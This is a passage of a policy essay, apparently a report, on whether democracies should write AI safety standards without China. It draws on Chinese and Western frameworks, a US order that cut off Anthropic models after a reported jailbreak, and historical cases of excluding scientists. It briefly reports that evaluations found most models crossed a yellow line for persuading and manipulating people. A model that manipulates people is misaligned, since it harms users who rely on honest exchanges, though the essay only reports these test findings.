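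A second fear is that China would shape shared standards to serve its own interests, as Air Street Press accused it of trying to do at the UN's telecoms agency. Some American allies have a similar fear about the United States. Mensch told POLITICO that American companies could make themselves unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mistral competes with those companies, so Mensch is not neutral, but the risk is real, and excluding China from the talks would not remove it.

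### What would a lead buy?

Anthropic argues that a large lead over China would make AI safer. If Chinese labs are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A lead of a year or two would give democracies what the company calls "breathing room" to set rules. The United States would also have more to offer or withhold in negotiations with China.

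The United States may well be able to get such a lead. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

It is less clear that anyone would use the lead for safety. Anthropic recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, stopping distillation, and exporting more American AI, but none of these policies commits a company to use the extra time for testing. American companies also race against one another, and would continue to even if China were two years behind. Hassabis describes the race as both commercial and geopolitical, and suggests that the new standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if necessary.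 Someone would still have to order that slowdown, though a lead over China would make it easier to accept.

The bargaining argument has a similar gap. A country that is far behind may be more eager to make a deal, or it may refuse to sign anything that would keep it behind. Chinese officials already object to the chip controls, and tighter ones could make them less willing to talk about safety. Anthropic's paper does not say how the United States would use its lead to get an agreement, or what it would offer China in return.

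### How a club's rules spread

The best precedent for starting with a small group of countries is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, though most had no part in writing the first version.

The task force puts pressure on countries by publishing a list, since it cannot fine anyone or send in police. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories that were not cooperating, including Russia, Israel and Panama. Its members told their banks to take extra care with customers from those places, which made it slower and more expensive to move money in and out. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), "to be noncompliant with FATF meant blacklisting in the financial markets". Russia changed its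 laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the task force the next year. China joined in 2007.

This is good evidence that outsiders will sometimes accept rules they did not write. It counts against Ryan's claim that people who have to follow rules must have helped shape them. Russia obeyed because it needed foreign banks, whatever it thought of the task force's legitimacy.

Altman and Lehane seem to think the same thing could work for AI. After the Évian lunch, Lehane said that standards could be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). That access would be a strong reason to sign up for a country with no frontier models of its own.

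In 2000, no country could do without the banks of New York and London for long, but China can already build AI models that are only months behind the best. The closest thing to bank access that the democracies control is the supply of advanced chips. Amodei's coalition would deny China those chips from the start, so it would have to offer to restore access if China met the standards. It's not clear that the US government would ever agree to that, since it restricts the chips partly for military reasons.

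The task force also asked for much less than Amodei does. It wanted governments to change their banking laws, and it admitted autocracies that did so. Even then, a government could pass the laws and barely enforce them. To copy the task force's success, an AI club would probably have to require only testing and reporting, and admit countries regardless of their political system.

Poorer countries might resent such a club even if they joined it. Ryan notes that developing countries appear just once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of AI's benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed to its dangers. They now have WAICO as an alternative, whereas countries on the task force's blacklist had none.

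### The order that cut off America's allies

If access to American models is the reward for joining, members need to know that they will keep it. The US government gave them reason to doubt this on 12 June 2026, when it barred all foreigners, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

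The government cited national security. According to The Next Web, the concern was a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said the problem did not justify such a drastic step. The company restored Fable 5 around the start of July, less than three weeks later.

The order made no exception for allies, so a bank in Toronto or a hospital in Berlin lost access just as a user in a hostile country would have. Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he was glad that American officials now saw frontier models as dangerous, according to Newsday (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed the need to "build out and diversify".

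Supporters of a coalition can reply that the order shows why one is needed. With agreed rules, the United States might have warned its partners or let those it trusted keep using the models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the G7 leaders discussed such a "trusted partners" scheme at Évian. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron went into the lunch looking for a way to get Europeans access through such partners.

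A scheme like that would reassure allies only if it limited what the American government could do in an emergency. Amodei's coalition would not impose such limits, because each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The United States could join and promise access, then issue the same order again.

One incident of less than three weeks is little to judge by, and no G7 country gave up on cooperation because of it. But several started to hedge. Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said at the lunch that the G7 should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. China is second now, and Gomez would like a country other than the United States to replace it.

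## Does leaving countries out split the standards?

Critics of democracies-only talks expect countries left out of writing a standard to write their own. Some do, but others give in and accept the existing one, as Russia did with the rules on money laundering. A lot depends on how much a country would gain from having the same standard as everyone else.

### Whose standard wins?

Choosing a standard is often what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. It doesn't matter much whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone there does the same. Safety standards are harder to agree on, because each government would like the others to adopt the standard its own companies already follow and its officials know how to check.

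In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how governments settled such disputes over radio, satellites and telecommunications. Krasner thought the governments were mainly arguing over who would gain more, whereas most researchers on international agreements at the time studied how countries could overcome ignorance and build institutions. In his view, the governments were choosing among deals on what economists call the "Pareto frontier", where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The more powerful side usually got the deal it liked best.

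Disputes over broadcasting into other countries and photographing them from satellites never led to an agreement. Krasner found that in both cases one side was much stronger and the two sides disagreed on basic principles. Governments did agree on how to divide radio frequencies, because no country could settle the matter alone. The rules later changed as power shifted.

AI safety has something in common with both kinds of dispute. Neither the United States nor China can make the other's models safe by itself, so both have a reason to agree. But they disagree on principles, such as what a model may say about politics.

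To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state's own safety standard is worth 2 points to it and a foreign one is worth 0. Matching the other side adds 3 points, because each can then use the other's test results. If the other side won't change its standard, the state gets 2 points for keeping its own and 3 for adopting the foreign one, so it adopts the foreign one.

Now suppose the other side wrote its standard without the state, and it fits the state badly. The tests might work poorly in Chinese, or the text might condemn the state's political system. The foreign standard is now worth −2 to the state. Adopting it gives −2 + 3 = 1 point and keeping its own gives 2, so the state keeps its own and there are two standards.

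Exclusion has this effect only if matching is worth between 2 and 4 points. At 5 points, the state would adopt even the badly fitting standard, and at 1 point it would have kept its own even if it had been included. The other side can also remove the benefit of matching by refusing to accept the outsider's test results even when the outsider follows the standard.

For most products, shared standards are useful because a company can sell the same goods everywhere. This benefit is probably small so far for tests of whether an AI model could help make a weapon, because hardly any government requires foreign developers to pass a particular test before selling a model. Hassabis's plan for compulsory American testing would change that by giving Chinese companies a commercial reason to meet an American standard.

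Some standards are prisoners' dilemmas rather than coordination games. Abbott and Snidal distinguish the two in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side gains by breaking a rule that the other keeps. No driver gains by switching to the wrong side of the road, but a lab that ignores a limit on training could get ahead of its rivals. Inviting China might be enough to get a common format for test results, but a common limit on training would need verification no matter which countries attended the talks.

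### Four possible outcomes

Drezner (2008), in *All Politics Is Global*, argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. In this theory, great powers are the governments with the largest markets, which at the time meant the United States and the EU. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Other countries mostly agree with the great powers | Other countries mostly disagree with them |
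|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone follows the same rules | Club standards: the great powers agree and press the rest to follow |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each great power recruits followers | Sham standards: countries agree on paper and little changes |

The money-laundering rules were club standards, whereas Drezner's main example of rival standards is genetically modified food. American regulators treated it much like ordinary food, while the EU required special approval and labels. The United States and EU members had sat together for years on the international body that writes food standards, but they disagreed because farmers, companies and consumers at home wanted different things.

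Two democratic powers produced rival standards even though they belonged to the same forums, so including a country in talks is not enough to prevent them. This counts against the worry that excluding countries splits the standards. If Drezner is right, leaving China out is more often a sign of disagreement than a cause of it.

The theory also gives a reason to be careful about inclusive talks. Governments that disagree but want to announce something are likely to end up with sham standards, which Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes as "so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect". The Bletchley Declaration, which both China and the United States signed, didn't commit either of them to any tests.

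According to Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be*, agreement among the great powers may be enough to bring the rest of the world along. Twenty years ago, a joint American and European AI standard could have done this. China is now a great power in Drezner's sense, with a huge market and its own frontier AI companies, so a standard set without it would be a club standard only if China eventually gave in. Otherwise, it would be one of two rival standards.

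### What the Chinese standards say

If excluding countries from talks has already split AI safety standards, Chinese documents should differ from Western ones on the dangers both sides care about.

The AI Safety Governance Framework has the broadest scope. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published version 2.0 as non-binding guidance in September 2025. It lists nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). One is that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the framework advises developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. It also covers loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

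China's national standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, is much more specific. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration system for AI services that can influence public opinion, so companies can't easily ignore it. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, eight named kinds of discrimination, and leaking trade secrets. The list does not include weapons knowledge or loss of control.

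In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for AI developers. It is by far the closest of the three to Western practice.

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Most of these companies are Western, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati firm G42. The EU's July 2025 code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act.

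| Document | Main dangers | Thresholds | Tests | Reporting | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Framework 2.0 | Nearly 30, including weapons and loss of control | Broad grades of risk | Calls for an assessment system | No binding duty | Yes |
| Chinese generative AI standard | 31, mostly illegal or harmful content | 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable | At least 2,000 questions | Supports registration with the regulator | Yes, listed first |
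| Shanghai–Concordia framework | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines | Public benchmarks, some of them American | No binding duty | No |
| Western company frameworks | Weapons, hacking, autonomous behaviour | Dangerous capabilities | Each company chooses | Mostly voluntary | No |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Each company sets its own | Company tests, usually with outside evaluators | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No |

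The Shanghai–Concordia framework uses thresholds much like those in American companies' frameworks. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to get and spread, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

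The national standard has a very different kind of threshold. A model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks, so up to one answer in ten can be unsafe. That may be good enough for rude remarks about someone's home region, but it would be useless for weapons, because a terrorist might need only one helpful answer.

To test for biological dangers, the Shanghai–Concordia framework prescribes two sets of questions that American researchers created, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A laboratory in California could give its own model the same questions, though the scores might still differ if the two teams ran the tests differently.

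Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing models in seven areas. They found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the tests in February 2026.

Under the national standard, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that never discusses China would do badly.

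The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents after they happen, while the Chinese system requires many services to register before they launch. These rules differ but don't conflict, because a company can follow both.

China and Western governments differ most over political content. The Chinese standard rules out answers that harm the "national image", and no Western government is likely to agree to that. But a company could filter such answers only in China. Political content would hinder common safety standards mainly if China insisted on including its rules, or if democracies insisted on a clause condemning them.

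Much of this convergence came after the United States and its partners founded the network of AI safety institutes without China in November 2024. The first version of the framework came out two months before the network's first meeting, and Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control more fully. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival.

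Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026 (*The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026) and has a separate framework for the risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). That same month, China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology (Wagner and Lindblad, *AI Safety in China*, 2026).

Chinese officials took up dangers that Western governments worry about despite being excluded from the network. They might have done more if they had been invited. The national standard's rules on political speech include numbers and a pass mark, but the official advice on biological weapons is still fairly general.

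### How much do the two countries agree?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared China and the United States more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says at home.

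Researchers read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" that it showed some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence suggested different views.

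| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, poor cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or computing power, liability, trial schemes |

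The countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Only one of the eight risks got the lowest grade, compared with five of the ways of governing it.

A "moderate" grade can hide a large gap. For example, American and Chinese documents both mentioned chemical weapons or dangerous chemicals. The American concern was how much easier it is to build a weapon with AI than with the internet, so a tester has to find out whether a novice gets further with the model than without it. A Chinese government-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography, as content that a model should not produce, so a tester only has to read the model's answers. TC260 also mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its generative AI standard in 2024, then removed the passage from a later draft.

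The study has important weaknesses. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. Many of these came from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't report how often the two graders agreed before discussing their differences. The study's documents are also older than every Chinese document in the comparison above.

The two countries already tested for different things in April 2024, before the institute network existed. China's exclusion from the network therefore can't have created the gap, though it may have kept it from closing.

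Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, also found that experts in both countries worry about AI escaping human control. This is weaker evidence because they searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so it doesn't show how common or influential these experts are.

### How China got a safety institute

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the Western institutes, in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) tell its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews.

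A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. At Bletchley in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes, and some of the Chinese experts became keen for China to have its own. In June 2024, Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety.

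Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute. The institute eventually became a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government didn't have to choose between them. CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit, where it presented a document calling for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

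This story gives critics of exclusion some support. Chinese experts saw the institutes begin at a summit to which Britain had invited them, and they wanted their own institute largely to join the international conversation. If Sunak had withdrawn the invitation, as Truss wanted, CnAISDA might have come later or not at all.

There is also some evidence that leaving countries out need not split the standards. China was absent from the network's first meeting but launched CnAISDA three months later. The experts copied an idea from a group that had excluded them. Singer and colleagues conclude that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a formal international body, as long as they suit each country's interests.

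Company promises spread in a similar way. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for action. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed at first, and two more joined later. But a Chinese industry alliance then wrote its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This is in theory a separate standard, but so far it looks more like a copy of the Seoul promises than a competitor to them.

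CnAISDA itself has done much less than its name suggests. As of June 2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA does not test models, though some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad, which is of little use if the other institutes won't meet it.

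The Chinese government may also have lost interest in CnAISDA. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned world AI organisation, now WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, it would be some of the best evidence that exclusion splits standards, because China would have moved from a body modelled on the Western institutes to one without the leading Western countries. But that was one commentator's forecast, and China had other reasons to set up WAICO, such as winning influence in developing countries.

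### Why standards differ anyway

The political content in China's AI standards has little to do with foreign meetings. The Chinese government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in July 2023, all before the Bletchley summit. It wrote these rules mainly to control information, and an invitation to every Western forum would not have changed that.

Sheehan and Singer also think the AI Safety Governance Framework is mainly for a domestic audience. The regulator released version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week, although it could have waited a week and presented it at the United Nations. Ten days after the release, TC260 asked Chinese organisations to help turn the framework's risk-grading system into a formal standard. The framework came with an official English translation, which suggests it was also meant for foreign readers. Still, it looks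 like a guide for Chinese officials and companies rather than a reply to the West.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. This lends some support to the 2023 argument that China's AI policy would harden. China's rules on dangerous capabilities are still quite vague, but they would be expensive to change once companies had built their testing around a national standard.

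Democracies also disagree with one another. When France and India announced their AI safety institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. But a month later, China's institute made catastrophic risks a priority. At the Paris summit that February, China, France and India signed the joint statement, but Britain and the United States refused. Meta, an American company, declined to sign the EU's code of practice, though several of its American competitors did.

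In early 2025, China's statements about loss of control were closer to Britain's than to France's. But the democracies can more easily work out their differences, because the institute network lets their testers compare results in detail.

### The standards China already helps to write

China is a full member of SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. The committee belongs to ISO and IEC, two organisations in which national standards bodies write voluntary standards. It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat.

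In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The committee had published 31 AI standards and was working on another 35. Rwanda and the Philippines took part, along with every country that had a safety institute at the time.

China and the West still write AI standards together in SC 42. But the committee works mostly on topics such as vocabulary, risk management and how to assess the robustness of neural networks. It has focused on AI in general, and has not decided how dangerous a frontier model must be before its developer should stop. ISO and IEC also work slowly, usually revising a standard only every five years, and AI models become outdated within that time.

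*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes to divide the work between three groups:

- **The United States and its partners** would agree on safety thresholds, because they have similar values and could act quickly. China might see these standards as illegitimate.
- **The United States and China**, perhaps with others, would agree on plans for responding to accidents, which could build trust.
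- **SC 42** would deal with terminology and technical matters that need very wide participation.

The plan is sensible in most respects, but settling thresholds without China seems like a mistake, since a country with a looser threshold could undercut the rest. The paper suggests that the partners could later submit their standards to SC 42, where China would have a vote, but by then China might well have its own thresholds.

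### Norms that travel without an invitation

Chinese and Western researchers read each other's work, which has probably done more to keep standards similar than any official forum. The Chinese company Tencent discussed American model evaluations in a white paper that Siddiqui and colleagues examined. Chinese scientists built SALAD-Bench, which tests language models for some of the same catastrophic dangers that worry Western labs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026) included contributions from Concordia AI and researchers at Oxford, MIT and Stanford.

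Companies are also taking part. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a risk framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Chinese labs release many of the best open-weight models, so a Chinese standard for them could be useful abroad, even to countries that leave China out of their talks.

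However, published papers rarely include the code and output logs that testers need to work out why their scores differ, and for weapons tests there are good reasons to leave these out. Chinese and Western testers may therefore adopt the same ideas and still get results they can't compare.

### Should anyone try to prevent the split?

Chinese officials often describe Western-led groups as "small cliques" and say that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference has made a similar complaint about zero-sum thinking, but it attributes fragmentation to differences in countries' levels of development, ability to govern AI, and priorities, as well as to rivalry between states. These differences would remain even if every forum admitted every country. The complaint about cliques is also less convincing because China writes its own national standards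 with Chinese organisations alone, as most countries do.

Others think governments should stop trying to agree on one set of rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of other governments are already building incompatible rules, and that companies should learn to work with them. It also argues that the most important decisions will come from the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI, rather than from summits.

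This is good advice for the everyday uses of AI that the article covers. A hospital in Lyon and a hospital in Chengdu can follow different rules for diagnostic software without putting each other's patients at risk. Two standards for whether a model can help make a biological weapon are much harder to accept when people in both cities can download the same model.

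## What happened when scientists were cut off from one another?

Politics has divided scientists before, and researchers have measured some of the damage. After the First World War, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. In 1983, Soviet psychiatrists left the World Psychiatric Association, which was about to expel them. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western climate scientists have had to work without data from research stations across the Russian Arctic.

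### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending the German army's conduct in Belgium, where it had killed civilians and destroyed the university library at Leuven. Six months later, Germany began using poison gas that some of its best chemists had helped develop. *Reorganizing chemistry after World War I* (Fauque, 2019) traces the idea of shutting Germany out of international science to these events.

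In September 1918 the French Academy of Sciences resolved to exclude the enemy states from all international scientific associations. Allied academies then met in London, Paris and Brussels, and in July 1919 they set up the International Research Council to oversee new unions for astronomy, chemistry and other fields. Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what was left of the Ottoman Empire could not join. Fox writes in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931* that even the German language was forbidden at congresses.

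The boycott also reached countries that had stayed out of the war. Chemists at first refused to put Philippe Guye, who worked in Geneva, on a committee because Switzerland had not accepted the Council's rules. Organisers kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919, about 85% of them in 1920 and still about half in 1925. Germany had sent 174 people to the world congress of mathematicians in 1908, but it sent none in 1920 or 1924. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of the world's top physicists, invited one German, Albert Einstein, who declined in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

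### Two tables of atomic weights

The boycott did produce a rival standard for atomic weights. Chemists need agreed weights to turn the results of an analysis into quantities, and the lack of them caused difficulties in trade in the late nineteenth century. An international committee proposed by German chemists began publishing a common table in the early 1900s.

*Atomic Weights and the International Committee* (Holden, 2004) recounts that after the First World War, the new chemistry union took over the atomic weights committee without any Germans. German chemists no longer considered the committee international, so they formed their own. The German committee reported every year, while the official one published only one revised table, in 1925, before the two sides reunited in 1930. They issued their first joint report in 1931. Critics of democracies-only AI talks expect excluded countries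 to form their own bodies in the same way.

Holden does not mention any harm from having two tables. Both committees were measuring the same atoms, so either could check the other's figures in a laboratory. Many safety standards, whether for nuclear reactors or AI models, are different because they involve a choice. Two governments cannot determine by experiment how much risk they should accept before they stop a company from releasing a model.

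### What the scientists lost

Before World War I, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library. It took about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) collected the arrival dates, which librarians had stamped on each journal, for *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, a study of how losing access to foreign research affected science.

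The three economists examined which recent research was cited in 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930. They sorted the citations by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, a foreign country on the same side, or the other side. After 1914, the other side's share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share.

Iaria and colleagues call this a decline of about 85%. The drop was clearly large, but the figure does not mean that 85% of the citations disappeared, because the 22 points combine the other side's loss with home research's gain. By the same method, citations to the top 1% of research from the other side fell by 131%, whereas an ordinary decline cannot exceed 100%.

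It seems more likely that scientists didn't know about their enemies' newer papers than that they read them and refused to cite them. If they had been refusing, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, and they did not. Papers from neutral countries showed no similar fall in foreign citations. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike, by about half a standard deviation, which suggests that they were working on increasingly different problems.

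Iaria and colleagues tested whether this made scientists less productive by following 8,734 university scientists. They compared fields that had relied on the best research from the other side with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had drawn heavily on German work, while American biologists had used it much less. After 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on research from the other side, the estimated fall was 55% relative to a field that relied only on home research.

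Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research from the other side as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists who had depended on the other side's research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

The study is careful, but it can't show how much of this the boycott caused. Its main estimates of productivity compare the years before the war with the whole period from the start of the war to 1930, so they combine the effects of the war and the boycott. The results hold up when Iaria and colleagues allow for war deaths or leave out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, and in the main comparison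 the gap between them and those who relied on research from enemy countries could be due to chance.

The fall in citations of recent research was 22 points during the war, 25 during the boycott and 19 afterwards. "Recent" means published in the previous five years, so a paper from 1920 could still have suffered from the loss of wartime journals. The war cut scientists off from one another, and the boycott probably prolonged the separation.

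### How the boycott ended

Support for the boycott faded before its rules changed. In 1922 scientists from neutral countries proposed inviting the Germans and Austrians, but the Allied majority voted the proposal down. A year later, the founders of the physics union agreed informally to do very little until German physicists could join, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. By then many American chemists also wanted the Germans back.

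Diplomats ended the split among scientists. The Locarno agreements of 1925 improved relations between France and Germany, and Germany prepared to enter the League of Nations. In June 1926 the International Research Council opened its membership to the former enemy countries.

Germany refused to join the Council. Some German scientists had started their own boycott, which made it harder to resume cooperation, according to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language*. But many others went to the congresses. In 1930 the chemistry union elected Fritz Haber, who had led Germany's work on poison gas, as a vice-president. A new organisation replaced the Council in 1931. German never recovered its old position as a language of science.

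This fits experts' warning before the Bletchley summit that a late invitation to China would be worth less than an early one. It also suggests that China might stay away for a while even if the institute network invited it now.

### A diagnosis for dissidents

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists declared many political dissidents mentally ill and confined them in hospitals. They often used a diagnosis called "sluggish schizophrenia", which the leading Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky had developed. It described a mild, slow form of schizophrenia that doctors could diagnose in people who had never had hallucinations. Van Voren, who has campaigned against the political abuse of psychiatry for decades, writes in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that thousands of dissenters were forcibly hospitalized.

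Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …*, traces the idea of mild schizophrenia to international networks of experts in the early twentieth century, and argues that its meaning changed as Soviet psychiatry became isolated. Much of that isolation came from inside the country. According to van Voren, a small group of psychiatrists with official backing monopolised contact with the outside world. Their colleagues had little chance to find out that foreign doctors might consider the same patients healthy.

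The World Health Organization (WHO) tested how much diagnoses differed between countries in its International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which began in the late 1960s. Psychiatrists in nine countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, interviewed about 1,200 patients using the same questions. Researchers could compare each centre's diagnoses with those of a computer program that applied the same rules everywhere.

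The first results, in 1973, showed that psychiatrists in both Moscow and Washington diagnosed schizophrenia too broadly. *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* attributes this to psychoanalytic ideas in the United States and the concept of "sluggish schizophrenia" in the Soviet Union. The exercise could reveal the problem in Moscow only because psychiatrists there took part. It resembled the joint tests in which the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes found out why their scores differed.

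American psychiatrists responded by adopting a much stricter definition in the next edition of their diagnostic manual, published in 1980. Soviet psychiatrists kept using the broad one. A shared test can show that two countries disagree, but it can't make either country change its method, especially if that country's government finds the old one useful.

Supporters of exclusion can point out that Soviet psychiatry also influenced psychiatry abroad. Schacht describes how the Soviet concept of schizophrenia entered the WHO's international classification of diseases. Air Street Press feared something similar when it argued against inviting China to Bletchley.

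### Did exclusion put pressure on Soviet psychiatry?

The World Psychiatric Association addressed the abuses at its 1977 congress in Honolulu and adopted the profession's first code of ethics, the Declaration of Hawaii, which said that psychiatrists must never use their skills to mistreat people. Soviet cases created the need for the code, according to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*. In a separate, very close vote, the association condemned the political misuse of psychiatry and named the Soviet Union.

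American psychiatrists disagreed about how hard to push. Some wanted confrontation, and others complained that they were "alienating our Soviet colleagues", as one participant recalls in Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*. The abuses continued. The Soviet society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association in January 1983, a few months before a congress that was almost certain to expel it.

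Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists then proposed conditions for the Soviets' return. They would have to show "sincere co-operation" and give concrete evidence that the abuse was declining, according to *Athens and beyond* (1989).

Six years later, in early 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's government let a team of American psychiatrists interview suspected victims and visit hospitals, although Soviet psychiatric leaders objected. *Psychiatry Group May Readmit Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that the association's executive committee voted 4 to 0 soon afterwards to readmit the Soviets provisionally. The full congress agreed in October, with conditions, and in 1991 the association sent its own team to check on progress.

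Exclusion probably helped, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Little changed until a new Soviet leader wanted better relations with the West and more openness at home. The association could then ask for inspections in return for readmission. If the Soviets had still been members, it would have had less to bargain with.

The results were also incomplete. Human Rights Watch complained that the officials responsible for the abuse were still in their posts, and that the Soviet society had got back in through "last-minute apologies and dubious promises". In 2021 the association publicly congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, on his 90th birthday.

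The psychiatrists' approach still had an advantage over the boycott of German science, which was based on nationality, so a German physicist in 1920 could do nothing to qualify for a conference. The Soviet society faced conditions about its conduct, and outsiders could talk to patients to check whether it had met them. A group of AI safety institutes could similarly admit any country whose labs published their test results. China would find it far harder to meet Amodei's condition about repression.

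### When a government cuts off its own scientists

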